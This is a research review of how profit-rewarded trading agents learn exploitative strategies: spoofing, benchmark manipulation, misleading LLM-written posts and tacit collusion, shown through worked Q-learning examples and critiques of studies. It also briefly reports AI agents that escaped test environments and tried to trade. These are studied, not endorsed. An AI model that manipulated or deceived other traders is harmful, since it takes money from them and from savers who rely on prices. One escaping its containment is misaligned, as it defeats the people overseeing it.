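# Exploitative strategies among AI agents in shared markets: how they arise, spread and can be governed

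## Profitable strategies that harm a market, and who trades with AI today

Computer programs have placed orders on financial exchanges for decades, and some now adjust their behaviour according to what has made money before. Such a program can find a strategy that profits at the expense of others in the market, or by weakening something they all rely on, such as the ability to sell quickly at a fair price. Economists, regulators and computer scientists study how programs find these strategies, what happens when many programs use them at once, and which rules limit the damage. Much of the evidence concerns stock and futures exchanges, but the same questions arise in cryptocurrency markets and in online shops where software sets the prices.

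### How an exchange works

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell in order of price. Suppose the highest offer to buy (the bid) is $9.99 and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is $10.01. There are 200 shares for sale at $10.01, another 300 at $10.02 and 500 at $10.05. Someone who wants 200 shares at once pays $10.01 for each. Someone who wants 1,000 has to buy everything up to $10.05 and pays $10,033 in all, a little over $10.03 a share, and the cheapest share left may then cost $10.08. A trade's price impact is how much it moves the price. A market has good liquidity when people can trade a lot quickly with little price impact.

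Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01 earns two cents per share, and other traders can deal immediately instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. The two cents have to cover losses from price changes while the market maker is holding shares, and from trades with customers who know more about the company. To limit these losses, market makers watch the order book for signs of where the price is heading. Many new buy orders suggest that the price is about to rise, so a prudent market maker raises both its prices. Other traders can exploit this response by posting orders they do not intend to carry out.

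### Fixed rules and learning agents

The simplest trading programs follow a fixed rule, such as buying a share on one exchange and selling it on another when a buyer there offers a higher price. The programmer can predict from the rule what the program will do. A learning agent is a program that changes its own strategy in response to its results. Its developer decides what it can observe, which actions it can take (placing an order, cancelling one, choosing a price) and what counts as success, which in trading usually means profit. The agent then develops a strategy by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a common method, it repeats the actions that brought more reward. The developer may have to watch the agent trade to find out what its strategy is.

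Agents that run on large language models are newer. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the automation of finance into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) by how much of the work the software does, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. Older programs followed a narrow rule or made a prediction, while an agent can gather information, form a plan and place the order itself. Such an agent need not be a learning agent in the sense just given, because it can follow a customer's plain-English instruction to buy $200 of Ford stock without ever having been rewarded for trading profit. Much of the research on harmful strategies concerns programs that learn from profit, but the trading products that brokers launched in 2026 are mostly language-model agents that follow a customer's instructions. The research results therefore don't automatically apply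 to these products.

### Private profit and everyone else's payoff

Let P be the profit that a strategy brings its user, and let E be the total change in everyone else's payoffs compared with what they would have had if the user had stayed out. The strategy is exploitative when P is positive and E is negative, and this report calls such a strategy an "exploitative niche". This is a working definition, and the term is not an established one. Related terms in the literature include manipulation, where a trader deceives others about supply or demand; rent extraction, where someone takes a share of value without adding any; and externalities, where a deal harms people outside it.

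Some exploitative strategies are also destabilising: the harm they do grows faster than the number of users. If H(n) is the total harm that n users do to everyone else, a strategy is destabilising when the harm per user, H(n)/n, rises with n. Suppose one user costs the rest of the market $100. If the harm per user stayed the same, ten users would cost it a predictable $1,000. If they cost it $10,000 instead, each user is making the others more harmful. Programs that sell whenever the price falls can be destabilising, because every sale pushes the price down and triggers the next program, as happened in the flash crash of May 2010.

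A simple example shows how little can be learned from P alone. Someone on one exchange will sell a share for $10.00, and someone on another will pay $10.10. A trader buys from the first, sells to the second and keeps ten cents, so P is $0.10. E depends on what the share was worth to the seller and the buyer. If the seller would have accepted as little as $9.95 and the buyer would have paid up to $10.15, each gains five cents, so E is +$0.10. They could not have traded with each other directly because they were on different exchanges.

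Another trader owns one share in a market where buyers are paying $10.00. This trader posts orders to buy several thousand shares just below that price, with no intention of buying any. Others mistake the orders for real demand and raise their bids. The trader sells the share for $10.10 and cancels the orders, and the price drops back to $10.00. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal in the United States and many other countries. P is again $0.10, but the buyer has overpaid by ten cents, which puts E at −$0.10. The harm probably goes further, because market makers who lose money to false orders protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and some people no longer trade at the wider gap. If this prevents just one trade in which the buyer and seller would each have gained five cents, E falls to −$0.20, and the other participants have together lost more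 than the spoofer made.

A learning agent rewarded only for profit receives the same ten cents in both cases, because its reward doesn't include E. The exchange and the agent's owner can read P from a daily account statement, but E isn't recorded in anyone's accounts. This is a large part of why the problem is hard for developers and regulators.

Most profit-seeking in markets is useful, so a definition that condemned every successful trader would be worthless. This definition excludes the ordinary cases. A market maker's two cents pay for a service that customers want, and the trader who closed the gap between the exchanges left both strangers better off. But two difficulties remain.

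Whether a trader who closes a price gap helps or harms the buyer and seller depends on what would have happened without the trader. Suppose the buyer and seller in the first example would have found each other a moment later and traded at $10.05. Each would have gained ten cents instead of five. The trader therefore leaves them ten cents worse off in total, and E is −$0.10, even though the trader's purchase and sale are the same as before. When many fast traders are chasing the same gap, the one who arrives first may contribute very little.

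The other difficulty is deciding whose gains and losses to count. A researcher correctly concludes that a company's shares are worth $10.50 and buys one at $10.01, so the seller misses out on 49 cents. If only these two people count, E is −$0.49 and honest research looks exploitative. But the purchase also moves the price slightly closer to the share's real value, which helps people who never dealt with the researcher, such as a saver buying shares for a pension next month. There is no settled way to put a dollar value on that help. The label "exploitative" is easiest to justify when the profit depends on misleading other traders or using up something they share, because then no plausible benefit to others offsets the loss.

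### Markets as an ecology of strategies

Both P and E also depend on who else is in the market. This is the central idea of *Market force, ecology and evolution*, a paper from around 2000 by J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who co-founded a trading firm. Farmer treats a trading strategy as something like a species, and the money behind it as the size of the population. Strategies leave patterns in prices, and other strategies profit from those patterns.

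A pension fund that buys a large block of shares over several days pushes the price up a little each day. Trend followers, who buy whatever has been rising, can profit from this rise. If they do well, they attract more money, and their buying starts to push the price up earlier and further than the pension fund's orders would have. Their success eventually changes the conditions that made it possible, because the share becomes plainly expensive and investors who compare prices with companies' earnings profit by selling to the trend followers.

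A strategy can live off another without harming it. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) simulates a market with investors who look for cheap shares, trend followers, and traders who buy and sell more or less at random. Each group's returns depended strongly on how much money the others had. Near the point where no group had an advantage, adding money to one group raised the returns of the other two. Biologists would call this mutualism, and the relation between market makers and impatient customers is arguably similar.

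The comparison with biology has limits, since a trading firm can redesign its strategy overnight and an exchange can rewrite its rules. But it is still a reason for caution about testing one program alone against past prices, because such a test leaves out other traders' reactions, which may produce most of the profit or most of the harm. A regulator who removes one strategy also changes what all the others earn.

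### How far AI agents trade today

Professional firms have so far handed little of their actual trading to AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", and added that this could change quickly. Breeden relies here on *AI in Trading* (2026), a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body led by market participants. FMSB describes the use of more advanced AI in wholesale markets as being "at a relatively early stage". The speech and the review are best read as one piece of evidence from the industry itself.

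A survey figure that appears to contradict them does not measure how many firms let an agent trade. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found agentic AI in active adoption at 52% of the 352 finance firms that responded. That includes the 29% that were running pilots; only 23% had got further. The question also covered every function of a firm, from writing software to answering customers. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), more accurately describes firms as "already experimenting with agentic AI". In trading and portfolio work, 40% of fintech firms and 42% of traditional institutions reported using or piloting AI of any kind, including older machine learning. The firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, between October 2025 and January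 2026.

Reports from late 2026 still describe caution. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of the firms in another survey had generative AI in production. Traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though their own jobs are at stake. Some employers of traders see it differently. *AI could shrink trader roles* reports that managers at DekaBank and at BNP Paribas's asset-management arm consider hedging, the management of risk positions and bond trading ready for automation. One manager raised the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager.

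Conference speakers said that live use of AI in core trading work was limited, but Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, suspected that firms were building more ambitious systems than they described on public panels. Most of this testimony fits Gong's expectation of "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working under human supervision and within set limits.

Small private investors have moved faster. The American broker Robinhood (2026) says more than 150,000 customers opened accounts for AI agents between May and late September, about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026). Roberts also writes that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure counts each time an agent uses one of its tools, which could include looking up a price. The number of trades must be lower, and Robinhood did not give it. The agents Robinhood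 was about to build into its app can spend only the money in a separate account, and the customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off.

Other brokers and exchanges also let customers connect their own agents. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among them, and Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, adds the cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit. Some agents that try to trade on exchanges aren't acting for a customer. Ang also reports a finding by the research lab Transluce that AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the exchange Quidax, without success, over two days in September 2026, during a period when agents had escaped from AI companies' test environments.

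A private investor's order is usually too small to move prices much, but many such orders arriving together could. Robinhood's customers choose from a short menu of models, and Roberts asks what would happen if their agents all moved into or out of an asset at once. Breeden has the same concern about professional markets, where agents that respond alike to the same trigger could worsen market stress. The Dutch market regulator, the AFM, lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms and the exploitation of other people's order flow among the risks in *AI in Capital Markets*. None of these warnings documents a case in which AI agents have damaged a real market in this way.

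For now, the evidence on exploitative strategies comes mainly from simpler algorithms, many of them following fixed rules, and from simulations. Exchange records show what these algorithms did with real money, but researchers can't rerun a trading day without them, so any figure for E is an estimate. In a simulation, researchers can remove one agent, rerun the market and compare what the others earn, but it is unclear whether simulated traders behave enough like real ones for the results to hold in real markets.

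## How one learning agent discovers a strategy that exploits others

A learning agent can arrive at spoofing without any concept of deception. It only has to try enough actions in a market where misleading orders earn more than honest ones, and record what each action earned. The process is easy to follow in Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, because the agent stores everything it learns in a table of numbers.

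### Learning from profit, step by step

A Q-learning agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a reward and updates one number in its table. That number, Q(s,a), estimates all the reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. The update rule is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the situation it is now in. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, and the square bracket is the gap between this and the old estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes.

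Suppose an agent bought a share for $10.00. It can sell at once for $10.02, a profit of 2 cents. Or it can pay a 1-cent fee to post large buy orders just below the market price. Other traders then raise their bids, and the agent can sell for $10.10, a profit of 10 cents before the fee, and cancel the orders. The agent's value estimates all start at zero, with learning rate α = 0.5 and discount factor γ = 0.9.

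In the first round the agent happens to sell at once, so its estimate for an immediate sale becomes 0 + 0.5(2 − 0) = 1. In the second round it posts the orders instead. The fee makes the reward −1, and the estimates for the next step are still 0, so the estimate for posting becomes 0 + 0.5(−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.5. The agent then sells at the higher price, and its estimate for selling after the price has risen becomes 5. Posting still has a lower estimate than selling at once, because the profit has so far raised only the estimate for the later sale.

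The next time the agent posts, it pays the same fee, but the situation that follows now has a value of 5. The update raises the value of posting from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.5(−1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5) = 1.5, which is higher than the value of the immediate sale.

Learning agents choose partly at random, because an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would have sold at once in every round after the first and never reached this point. One common method, Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of its estimate. The last column below shows these probabilities.

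| Round | Estimate: sell at once | Estimate: post orders | Estimate: sell after the rise | Chance of posting next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1: sells at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| 2: posts, then sells | 1 | −0.5 | 5 | 18% |
| 3: posts, then sells | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 62% |
| 4: posts, then sells | 1 | 3.6 | 8.75 | 93% |

The buyer in this example pays eight cents more than the share would otherwise have cost. This loss counts towards E but is not in the update rule. The table also doesn't mark the orders as false. "Post buy orders" is one of several available actions, and a developer who had never heard of spoofing would include it because honest traders routinely post buy orders.

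*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) builds this point into a model of a market maker. The agent can place small or large orders on either side of the book. Spoofing takes two orders, a large one on one side followed by another on the opposite side, so no single action is a spoof. The result requires an agent that gives some weight to the future, as does the example above. With γ = 0, the example's estimate for posting would settle at −1, the fee, and the agent would have no reason to prefer posting.

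### From a best strategy to a discovered one

Researchers first asked when manipulation would be the best available strategy, leaving aside whether a program would find it. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents a trader's progress as a small grid. Each square is a portfolio, and the trader moves to a neighbouring square by buying or selling a contract, with a penalty of 1 per move. One square is blocked because nobody will trade the contract needed to reach it, but spoofing can move the block. From one starting square, the trader could reach the goal with two spoofing moves, compared with four moves of honest trading.

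When costs were equal, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. A fine that raised the cost of each manipulative action to 4.53 eliminated it. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, since some manipulative actions remained optimal even when they moved the block only 10% of the time. But Martínez-Miranda and colleagues labelled certain actions as manipulative in advance and chose grids on which those actions could be advantageous. The study therefore identifies incentives that favour spoofing but does not measure how common they are.

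Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, searched for profitable trading strategies with a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidates, keeps the most profitable and recombines them with random changes. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and its score was the profit it made in a simulated market with 900 other traders. After 15 million simulated markets, the most profitable strategy was to buy heavily at the start, wait while other traders mistook the rise for a trend and pushed the price higher, and then sell.

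Mizuta also ran the search with prices fixed in advance, so the candidate's trades couldn't affect them. Backtesting, the usual way of evaluating a trading program on past data, works the same way. The winning candidate then just bought shares when they were cheap. Manipulation appeared only when trades could move prices. However, the other traders behaved identically in every run unless the candidate's trades changed something, so the algorithm was fitting a plan to one market repeated millions of times. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, which shows that such a discovery is possible but not how easy it is.

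Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put a more realistic learner, a Q-learning agent, into a simulated exchange with 1,010 other traders. A thousand traded on their own estimates of the share's value, and ten fast traders used the order book to predict the next price movement. The agent received a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares or had unfilled orders. It could buy immediately, post a buy order slightly below the market, refresh that order, cancel it, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

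After ten simulated days of training, an agent that could only buy, sell or wait made $405 a day. Agents that could use all six actions made between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of the orders they posted. A separate program that Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing gave these agents an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. A spoofing strategy that Byrd had programmed by hand scored 0.842, and an honest strategy scored zero.

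The traders who read the order book lost far more than the agent gained. With posted orders of 2,500 shares, the agent made $61,764 a day, while nine of the ten book-reading traders lost an average of $756,587 each and the tenth lost $214,718. Their combined losses were about $7 million a day, more than a hundred times the agent's profit. Nearly all of that money went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book, at a few thousand dollars each. According to Byrd, the fast traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. Gains and losses in this market add up to roughly zero, so E for the other participants as a group is only about −$62,000. A regulator looking at E alone would miss the much larger transfer from traders who used the order book to those who didn't.

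Byrd then tried to train the agent not to spoof. The new reward multiplied the profit on each sale by one minus the spoofing score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.755 counted as $24.50. The agent's average score fell to 0.072 and its profit to $19,987 a day. A second method, which made the agent less likely to choose suspicious actions, gave similar results. Byrd concludes that these agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but nine of the book-readers still lost $86,130 a day on average under the modified reward. That was about a ninth of their earlier loss, but nearly fifty times what they lost to the agent that couldn't post orders. The agent may have found a milder way of misleading them that the detector missed, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the detector picks up.

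A trading agent's strategy can harm people who don't trade in the same market. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) studied a trader who also profits when a benchmark, a published price that other contracts refer to, moves in its favour. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review of risks from interacting AI agents, cites this work as a case in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate. The agent did worse on its market trades, but its gains from the benchmark more than made up for this. Whoever held the other side of the benchmark contracts would probably bear much of the loss.

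### Learning to move opinion

Traders can also mislead each other with words. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning agent control of a language model that wrote social media posts. The experiment replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities through a simulated exchange, where the agent traded about every 30 seconds. Each time, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 that set the tone of a post about the stock. The software turned this number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and included it in a request to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, which wrote the post.

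The posts went into an offline feed alongside others that a language model had written from the real orders. About once a minute, a second program read a random sample of the feed, classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. The learning agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Nobody told the agent what the second number did, and its only direction, in Byrd's words, was to "maximize rewards".

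Byrd ran 180 trials in which both programs traded but the agent did not post, and another 180 in which it could post. Posting raised the agent's average profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803 a day, with gains on seven of the nine securities. The program that read the posts lost 14% more on average. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to use its posts to steer the other program into trades that helped the agent.

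The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The reader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, while the agent gained an extra $270. Most of the extra profit apparently came from trades with the replayed orders, whose original traders could not react to the agent. The agent's profits also varied widely, with a standard deviation above $1,300 for seven of the nine securities, and Byrd doesn't test whether chance could explain the difference.

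The agent also traded on the same hour of data it had practised on. In Byrd's earlier test without the other program, its average profit fell from more than $500 on the practice hour to about $20 on a later half-hour, so a pattern of posts learned this way might not help on another day. The reader also kept relying on the feed, however badly it did. Byrd proposes replacing the reader with a learning agent, which might start to ignore the posts once they became misleading enough.

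### A manipulator made by its reward

The agents in Byrd's two studies were rewarded for profit, and the manipulation was a by-product. Researchers can also build an incentive to manipulate into the reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) did this in October in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*. They trained three types of agent on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI. All three were rewarded for their return after trading costs, adjusted for volatility. The "rational arbitrageur" was also penalised for volatility and frequent trading. The "retail herd-follower" earned a bonus for holding more when the price had been rising. The "manipulator" earned a bonus of κ|e(t) − e(t−1)|, where e is the fraction of its money invested and κ sets the size of the bonus. This bonus rewards trading a lot, and the researchers combined it with a low weight on future rewards.

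The study measures stress by counting the hours in which an agent's own strategy lost more than 2%. The herd-followers had the most frequent stress, but each episode was short. The manipulators had the fewest episodes and the longest ones. The arbitrageurs had the most stable returns relative to risk, even though their returns were the most volatile from hour to hour. On two of the three cryptocurrencies, however, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing.

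These results are weak evidence about manipulation. Each agent traded alone against recorded prices that it could not move, so the manipulator had nobody to mislead and E was zero by construction. The losses that count as stress are the agent's own. Aldridge and colleagues describe the results as a pilot, based on one training run per configuration and visual inspection of charts. Their manipulator is better understood as a trader that habitually buys and sells at a cost to itself, and the study does not show whether an agent rewarded for profit alone would have learned to do the same.

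### Would it work in a real market?

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, concludes from several simulations that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". It does in simulations, but the other traders in them are easy to fool. In Byrd's exchange, the traders that read the order book kept following the same signal while losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Real firms would notice such losses and change their programs, probably within days. In Mizuta's market, most of the traders were trend followers in practice, because the weight a trader put on recent price trends could be as high as 100, while the weight on the share's underlying value never exceeded 1.

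Real traders respond to the order book. Cartea and colleagues measured this for six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023. An offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 19% chance of finding a buyer within one second when the volume of buy orders at the best price was more than twice that of sell orders, and a 13% chance when the two were closer to balanced. A large false buy order can therefore speed up a sale, if other traders take it for a real one. With figures like these in their model, spoofing was optimal for all six stocks, provided the market maker was not too averse to holding unsold shares. The incentive weakened as the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

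This is the best evidence that the simulated incentive exists outside simulations, but it is indirect. The order books in the data were mostly lopsided for ordinary reasons, including genuine demand, and traders may respond less to a false order that vanishes a moment later. Cartea and colleagues found that their conclusion still holds if false orders tilt the book only some of the time, as long as the effect is substantial. Their calculation also gives the best strategy for a market maker in the model, which a real program might not find.

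An agent also has to be large enough for its effect on the price to stand out from ordinary movements. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this in a model where a trade 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. A trader can exploit this by buying in 20 small steps, each pushing the price up, and then selling everything in one step that pushes it down only slightly. After 500 practice rounds, a reinforcement-learning agent traded this way. Over 1,000 further trials, its average profit was reliably above zero when the price was calm or moderately volatile. At high volatility, neither its average profit nor that of a strategy computed with full knowledge of the model was reliably above zero.

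The high setting was the realistic one, since Tsaknaki and colleagues had derived it from the volatility of Microsoft shares. It is also unclear how much the agent discovered for itself, because the reward formula counted each purchase as income, which pushed the agent towards steady buying. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. Still, the study fits the common-sense view that a small customer's agent has little to gain from trying to move the price of a heavily traded stock. A thinly traded cryptocurrency would be a more promising target. Spoofing may also need less money than buying shares to push up the price, because a false order costs little unless somebody fills it.

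Byrd's spoofing agent had occasional days of catastrophic losses, probably because other traders had filled its false orders. In a simulation, such losses cost the firm nothing, and neither do the thousands of failed experiments that come before a profitable discovery. On a live exchange, the firm would pay for each of them, and some might be illegal. Backtesting avoids the expense, and Mizuta's comparison suggests that it also keeps an agent from discovering manipulation. But backtesting ignores price impact, which makes large trades look cheaper than they are, so firms have a reason to move beyond it. A simulator whose traders respond to the agent's orders corrects this error, but it also lets the agent learn to mislead them. The more faithfully the simulator reproduces real traders' reactions, the more likely it is that a misleading strategy learned there will also work on the exchange.

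## How several learning agents come to collude or move prices together

Byrd's spoofing agent was the only learner in its market, and the other traders followed fixed rules. When several agents learn side by side, the best strategy for each depends on what the others have learned. They may end up competing less than they could because each has found that holding back is more profitable. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when learning programs keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. A market with two traders illustrates why holding back can be profitable and what stops either trader from cheating.

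### Two traders and an underpriced share

A share trades at $10.00, and two traders know that it is worth $12.40. Call the gap v, so v = $2.40. Every share that either of them buys raises the price by λ, here a tenth of a cent, and both pay the price reached once all the buying is done. A trader who buys x shares while the other buys y makes a profit of

x[v − λ(x + y)]

Each trader picks the x that maximizes its profit, given y. Setting the derivative, v − 2λx − λy, to zero gives x = (v − λy)/(2λ). When both traders do this, each buys v/(3λ), or 800 shares. The price rises to $11.60, which leaves a profit of 80 cents per share, so each trader makes v²/(9λ), or $640.

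They could each earn more as a cartel by choosing the total X that maximises their joint profit, X(v − λX). That total is v/(2λ), or 1,200 shares. Each buys v/(4λ), or 600, the price rises to $11.20, and each makes v²/(8λ), or $720. Their profits are higher because the saving on each share outweighs the loss from buying fewer shares.

But if one trader sticks to 600 shares, the other earns the most by buying 3v/(8λ), or 900 shares. The trader who buys 900 then makes 9v²/(64λ), or $810, and the other's profit drops to $540.

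| | Shares bought | Final price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 800 and 800 | $11.60 | $640 and $640 |
| Both hold back | 600 and 600 | $11.20 | $720 and $720 |
| One cheats | 900 and 600 | $11.50 | $810 and $540 |

In a single round, then, the cartel falls apart. Now suppose that a new mispriced share comes along every round, and that each trader holds back only as long as the other does. After any cheating, both compete forever. With a discount factor γ, which plays the same role here as in Q-learning, holding back is worth 720/(1 − γ) in total. Cheating is worth 810 now plus 640γ/(1 − γ) from all the later rounds. Holding back is at least as good when

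720/(1 − γ) ≥ 810 + 640γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53. Both v and λ cancel out, so the size of the mispricing doesn't matter. The number of traders does. With n traders the threshold becomes (n + 1)²/[(n + 1)² + 4n], which is about 0.74 for nine.

The people who sell to the two traders lose $1,440 in total under the cartel, compared with $1,280 under competition. The cartel also hurts anyone who uses the price to judge what the company is worth, because the final price is now $1.20 below the share's real value instead of 80 cents.

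The threat of punishment works only if the traders can detect cheating. The cheater's 300 extra shares push the price up by 30 cents, which is easy to spot in a quiet market. If strangers' orders routinely move the price by $2, the other traders couldn't tell that anyone had cheated.

### Pricing programs in shops and petrol stations

Q-learning agents can learn to collude even though they can't reason about collusion or agree to it, as people can. They only record how much each action earned. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had such agents set prices for competing products, and the agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

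The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted, and the increase took about a year to appear. The delay is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But nobody inspected the software, and it may instead have made it easier for the stations' owners to follow each other's prices.

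Collusion should be harder on an exchange than among petrol stations. A station owner can read a rival's price off a sign, but a trader sees only a market price that combines the rival's orders with everyone else's.

### A simulated market with informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether collusion persists despite this difficulty. Their simulated market resembles the two-trader example. Each round brings a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and two informed traders know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders submit random orders, for instance because they need cash. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and less when it is above. A market maker sees only the combined total of the informed and random orders,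 and sets a price that keeps both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

Q-learning agents replace the informed traders. Each agent observes the last round's price, the last asset's value and the new asset's value, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. The discount factor is 0.95, well above the threshold in the example. The agents don't know they have a rival and cannot communicate.

Dou and colleagues score the outcome on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. The average score over 1,000 runs of each version stayed between 0 and 1 at every level of random trading. It was highest when there was very little random trading or a great deal of it, but the agents behaved differently in those two cases.

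### Quiet markets: punishing a price that moves too far

With little random trading, the average score was about 0.75. This high score corresponds to profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than it would under competition ($720 against $640 in the example).

The agents had learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously if the last price had moved moderately for an asset of that value, and aggressively for a while if it had moved too far. To show this, Dou and colleagues let the agents finish learning and then added a surprise random order that pushed the price against them. When the surprise was about 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents on average did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount in each case, and reacted more weakly in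 the round after. Because the agents reacted to the price alone, an unlucky random order could set off a punishment even though nobody had cheated.

The researchers also forced one agent to place a larger order for a single round. It earned more in that round and its rival lost money. In the next round both agents traded aggressively and both did badly.

Dou and colleagues attribute the ability of agents that know nothing about their rivals to learn to punish them to the sequence in which the agents learn. Early on, both agents choose their orders mostly at random, and large orders do well against a random opponent. As the agents experiment less, both settle on large orders. They then drive the price against each other in every round, and their estimates of the value of large orders slowly fall.

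Eventually, the agents come to estimate that small orders earn more than large ones after a moderate price move. Both then place small orders, which keeps the next price move moderate, so the situation repeats and both keep earning well. After a large price move, small orders never gain this advantage, because the other agent is still placing large ones. The result looks like a threat, although each agent has only learned which order size earns more after each kind of price move.

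The score of 0.75 is weaker evidence of collusion than it appears. The agents could choose among 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. In the two-trader example, the range would be 580 to 820 shares. Two agents choosing among these sizes at random would score about 0.68 on average.

Dou and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they stopped the agents from seeing the last price. The agents had the same menu of choices, but their collusion score fell to zero. They were able to learn to compete, and the ability to react to past prices had led them away from it.

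Two other results fit the simple theory. Collusion in the quiet market grew stronger as the researchers raised the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, which gave future profits more weight, and weaker as they increased the number of agents from four to nine.

### Noisy markets: giving up on large orders too soon

In the noisiest of the main experiments, random orders were 1,000 times as large as in the quiet one. An agent could infer almost nothing from the price about what the other agent had done, and the punishments disappeared. Profits still stayed above the competitive level, because the agents had wrongly learned to avoid large orders.

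The two-trader example shows how this happens. Suppose the other trader buys 600 shares, and an agent has correctly estimated that an order of 900 shares earns $810 on average and an order of 600 earns $720. For simplicity, assume the agent ignores the future and has a learning rate of 0.5. It places the large order, but noise traders buy 2,000 shares in the same round and push the price up by another $2.00. The agent loses $990, and its estimate for the large order drops from $810 to −$90.

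From then on, the agent prefers the small order. A small order can meet the same bad luck, but the loss would be only $480, and the estimate for small orders would fall to $120, still higher than the −$90 for large ones. The agent therefore keeps placing small orders, and further experience gradually corrects its estimate for them. It places the large order again only when it experiments at random, so its estimate for large orders can stay at −$90 for a long time.

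Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold 2,000 shares instead, the estimate for the large order would have jumped to $1,710. The agent would have kept placing large orders and soon learned that they usually earn much less. But when the estimate is too low, it often goes uncorrected because the agent stops placing large orders. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, since the agent cuts off a good option after a few bad results. When both agents do it, they trade cautiously and both profit.

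The forced-order experiment came out differently in noisy markets. When the researchers made one agent trade more, it earned a higher profit in that round and its rival did not react. The agent still went straight back to its old order size, passing up an easy gain. Dou and colleagues therefore describe collusion in noisy markets as "artificial stupidity" and in quiet markets as "artificial intelligence". They note that Calvano and colleagues might not call the noisy case collusion, because there is no punishment.

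The same thing happens at any level of random trading when few investors ignore news. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's true value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so the price again contains too little information for them to monitor each other.

Other researchers have found similar caution in Q-learning agents. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a conference, cites a study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers did not undercut each other's prices. In Yang's own work, Q-learning speculators in a model of financial crises attacked less often, preventing some crises. So a bias that raises profits at other traders' expense in one market can make another market safer.

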